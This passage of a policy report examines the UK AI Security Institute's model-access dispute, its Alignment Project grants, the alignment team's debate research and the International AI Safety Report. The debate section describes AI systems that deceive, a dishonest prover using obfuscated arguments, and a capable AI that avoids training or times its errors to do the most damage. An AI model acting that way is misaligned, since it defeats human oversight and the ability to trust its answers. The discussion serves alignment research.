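| GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November | Unclear; AISI published results on 1 December |
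| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Unclear |

### Fragile or valued?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the dispute as a sign that AISI can no longer count on privileged access, even though the companies restored it "after 17 days". That is the time between two newspaper reports, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the interruption may have lasted 40 days or more, during which Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models. The White House request may not be the only reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had also become more careful about outside cyber tests.

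The quick reversal could plausibly mean that Washington or the companies valued AISI's work, but neither the White House nor the companies explained the decision publicly. The reversal may have had more to do with American policy than with AISI. Two days before the Telegraph's report, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and The Straits Times described the reversal as part of a softer stance on international safety work. The original request concerned the order of testing, so it does not imply a low opinion of AISI's work.

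The companies' behaviour is better evidence of the institute's value. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release, and Anthropic worked closely with AISI and exchanged findings with it during an investigation that reflected badly on Anthropic's own model. But the dispute showed that AISI also needs the goodwill of the US government, which no British agreement with a developer can guarantee. AISI can lose access to a model if the US government withholds permission, even when the developer values its testing.

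The renaming played little visible part in this. None of the reported reasons for the request or its withdrawal concerns AISI's name or remit, and the official's argument would have applied equally to an AI Safety Institute. If Britain chose the new name partly to please the Trump administration, as Meyer suspected, the change did not secure reliable access. The closer link between AI and national security may have mattered more, since the US government was coming to treat the most capable models as a security concern regardless of what Britain called its institute.

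### What a legal right would change

A legal right of access would stop a company from refusing AISI for its own reasons. It could also make the institute more independent, because it could publish unwelcome results without fear that the developer would withhold its next model. That would partly provide the evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" that Khlaaf wanted.

A British law would do much less against another government. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to organisations in the United States. If the US government imposed export controls like those of June 2026, a developer might have to choose between breaking American law and staying out of the British market. AISI would need an agreement with the US government as well as a British law.

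The law would also have to define access. Otherwise a company could hand over a model the day before release, with its filters on and its chain of thought hidden, and AISI would learn little. Developers now voluntarily provide more than that, but some might do only the minimum if the law compelled them. Developers could also reasonably ask AISI to prove that it can contain their models, especially after July 2026.

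Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures in the Cabinet Office announcement concern essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but do not include a right to test models. Narayan asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and left developers to judge whether they could.

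## The Alignment Project and the International AI Safety Report

AISI also supports research by people it does not employ. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers who study how to keep AI under human control. Since the Bletchley summit it has helped run the International AI Safety Report, in which independent scientists summarise what is known about AI's risks. Both continued the older safety mission after February 2025, although the fund's future is now in doubt.

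### The alignment team's plan

The alignment team at UK AISI published its plan in May 2025, a day after the institute's wider research agenda. The team believed that no known technique would be reliable for AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It wanted many more researchers to work on the problem at once, and planned to bring them in by four steps:

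1. Take a proposed method of aligning AI and sketch a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use.
2. Find the gaps, which are claims in the argument that nobody can yet support.
3. Turn each gap into a defined problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.
4. Find experts in that field who don't yet work on alignment, and pay them to solve it.

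Under this plan, a mathematician could solve one problem without understanding the whole safety case. The team thought the problems it already knew of could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

The institute's alignment research began with honesty, because many of the ways AI could cause a disaster involve deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do harm. The institute most closely examined debate, a method that trains an AI through a game meant to reward honest and accurate answers. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims: that the AI learned to play the game well, that good play rewards correct answers, that the AI will behave much the same after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

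Each claim has gaps. An AI might avoid trying out behaviour that training would reinforce, and so never learn to play well. Even successful training usually leaves a small error rate. If a capable AI could choose when to make its errors, it could make them when they would do the most damage.

### Arguments that are too long to refute

The claim that good play rewards correct answers has a gap called the obfuscated arguments problem. In one form of debate, an AI called the prover supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. An opponent disputes one of these, the prover splits that one too, and this repeats until a person can check the remaining claim. If the original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false. An opponent who can find the false one in every round will expose the prover.

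But the opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is. Suppose the prover claims that an enormous number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly. The prover splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent disputes one part, the prover splits that part into ten, and so on.

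After 20 rounds, the debate could have ended in any of 100 billion billion ranges. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent may be sure that the prover is wrong. But if only one of those ranges contains a factor, an opponent who has to guess has one chance in 100 billion billion of reaching it. If the debate ends in any other range, the human judge finds no factor and rewards the prover for a false claim.

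In general, a dishonest prover can build such an argument in polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably as the problem gets larger. But refuting it can take exponential time, where each extra step multiplies the work.

The team was developing a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent, called the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. The prover has to show that an estimate is wrong. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten parts a 10% chance of containing the factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is cannot improve on those estimates.

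This makes an honest prover's task harder. If the number is prime, the estimates are wrong, but after 20 rounds the error is too small for anyone to notice. The team therefore expected to need an assumption called stability, under which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This gave outsiders further problems to work on. Complexity theorists could look for ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones, and experimenters could check whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments in practice.

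One reader who replied to the agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought solutions to many of the smaller problems would still be useful. The reader also doubted that every problem could be separated so neatly. For example, human judges make systematic mistakes, and fully describing them might be as hard as solving alignment itself. The team responded by assuming only that judges are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, and designing a debate that reports uncertainty when those mistakes could change the result.

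This approach began before the renaming. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that the institute set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in 2024 and later split it into several teams. The alignment team was more recent, and AISI still called it new in a June 2025 job advertisement.

### From small grants to a large fund

AISI's first grants were smaller and mostly concerned other subjects. It announced the Systemic Safety Grants at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each project received up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million. Researchers studied AI in judicial decisions, safety training for union workers, and models that can work out where someone took a photograph.

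AISI announced the winners under its new name. The winning proposals still included work on misinformation and privacy, two of the social harms in its 2023 remit. None of the 20 titles mentions bias, although AISI had invited proposals on it.

On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, AISI opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* lists research on cyberattacks and misuse as examples of what the fund would support. Those topics suit the new name better than alignment, which was the subject of the largest scheme, launched that summer.

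DSIT launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, several philanthropic funders and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered money for start-ups.

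Kyle overstated alignment's role when he said at the launch that it had been at the heart of AISI's work "since day one". Alignment was not one of the four areas in AISI's 2024 plan. The institute had studied loss of control from the start, however, and the fund was a large new commitment to preventing it.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote online that about 100 of them were very promising and that the project needed another £13–17 million to support them. In February 2026 OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three other funders also joined, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

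AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 projects in eight countries. If the projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum under the earlier schemes.

The projects draw on fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. AISI picked out three as examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.
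- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems in check. Developers can make an AI forget what it has learned, for instance, which gives them a way to influence its behaviour that doesn't exist with people.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With current methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will learn. They want to know whether greater predictability would help developers steer a model towards aligned behaviour.

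The choice of LawZero raises a possible conflict of interest, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI said expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. It did not say whether the advisory board helped choose the winners, or how it handled conflicts of interest.

AISI already relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models, and now also relies on them to help fund one of its largest programmes. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The money also goes to outside researchers rather than to AISI's testers, so the companies have little direct influence over the tests. But they could withdraw their funding, so AISI would have one more reason to avoid a dispute with them.

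### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of grants that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). But by August, AISI was telling applicants in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page included no reason for the change and no research results. The lack of results means little, since AISI had announced the awards only six months earlier.

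Several people behind the project were leaving by then. In June 2026 Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team announced Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit in California. They founded it with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models learn, and expected more of AISI's alignment team to join them. One of the two colleagues, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departure may explain why there was no second round, though AISI did not make that connection.

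Nothing suggests they left because of the new name. Irving gave family reasons for moving back to California, called AISI a favourite job, and planned to keep advising the institute. Resolution is pursuing much the same ideas, including debate. Its founders want to raise $100–150 million at first, several times the size of the Alignment Project. Some of the research AISI began may therefore grow faster outside the British government than it would have inside.

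### Should AISI fund research at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not become a research funder because they worry about overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. The Alignment Project supports their argument. The alignment team read more than 800 applications and then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their proposals, which took time the team could have spent on its own research.

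The first argument for the programme is that there is too little independent research. Irving once believed that most technical safety work belonged inside AI companies, which have the best access to advanced models, but came to think this was wrong. Irving argues that companies' safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, which may all fail, while outsiders might find others. AISI can also fund work on the gaps in a safety case, which an ordinary funding body might not recognise.

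These are good reasons for AISI to help choose the problems, but it doesn't have to run the whole competition. For the Systemic Safety Grants, two parts of UKRI led the assessment, more than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist, and AISI made the final selection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want something similar for other subjects. They suggest that AISI and ARIA jointly plan research on tracing the actions of AI agents, with AISI advising on priorities. A second Alignment Project run this way would address much of their objection.

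### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments agreed to commission a report on the science of advanced AI. Britain appointed Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government said the report would summarise existing research on the risks of frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. AISI compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

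Bengio has the final say over the report, under rules the UK government published in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations advises on the content. The writers are independent, and they and the chair had "full discretion" over the latest edition's content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026).

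AISI and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, share the secretariat, which gives the writers operational support. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from that November, lists eight secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila. Because AISI's role is to support the writers, the report's findings are not AISI's, and a change in its contents would not necessarily reflect a change at AISI.

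### The report before and after the renaming

The interim report came out in May 2024. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, just over two weeks before the renaming. It had 298 pages and 96 expert authors, according to GRIP's *First International AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The report kept "safety" in its title after the renaming. Bengio's team published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full report, with more than 100 contributors, in February 2026.

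The International AI Safety Report still covers general-purpose AI, but its emphasis may have shifted. In *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK government described the first full report as covering AI's "risks and capabilities". Bengio and colleagues describe the second as covering "emerging risks", a phrase that fits long-established harms such as bias less well. If the scope has narrowed, the change resembles AISI's own, but the report's writers made that decision.

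International support stayed broad, and AISI's new name did not drive countries away. The advisory panel for the interim report had representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Nearly all the countries still took part in the second full report, for which 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) nominated members.

AISI's role stayed the same too. In January 2025 Britain promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a permanent international home for the report. A year later the secretariat was still in AISI, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the report's Office of the Chair.

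The United Nations may offer an alternative to the International AI Safety Report. On 1 July 2026 its scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report, and the UN (2026) expects to publish a full one in 2027. The panel has members from every region and studies the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Governments may want both reports, since the International AI Safety Report concentrates on safety. If they decide that one is enough, AISI could lose its role as the report's secretariat for reasons unrelated to its renaming.
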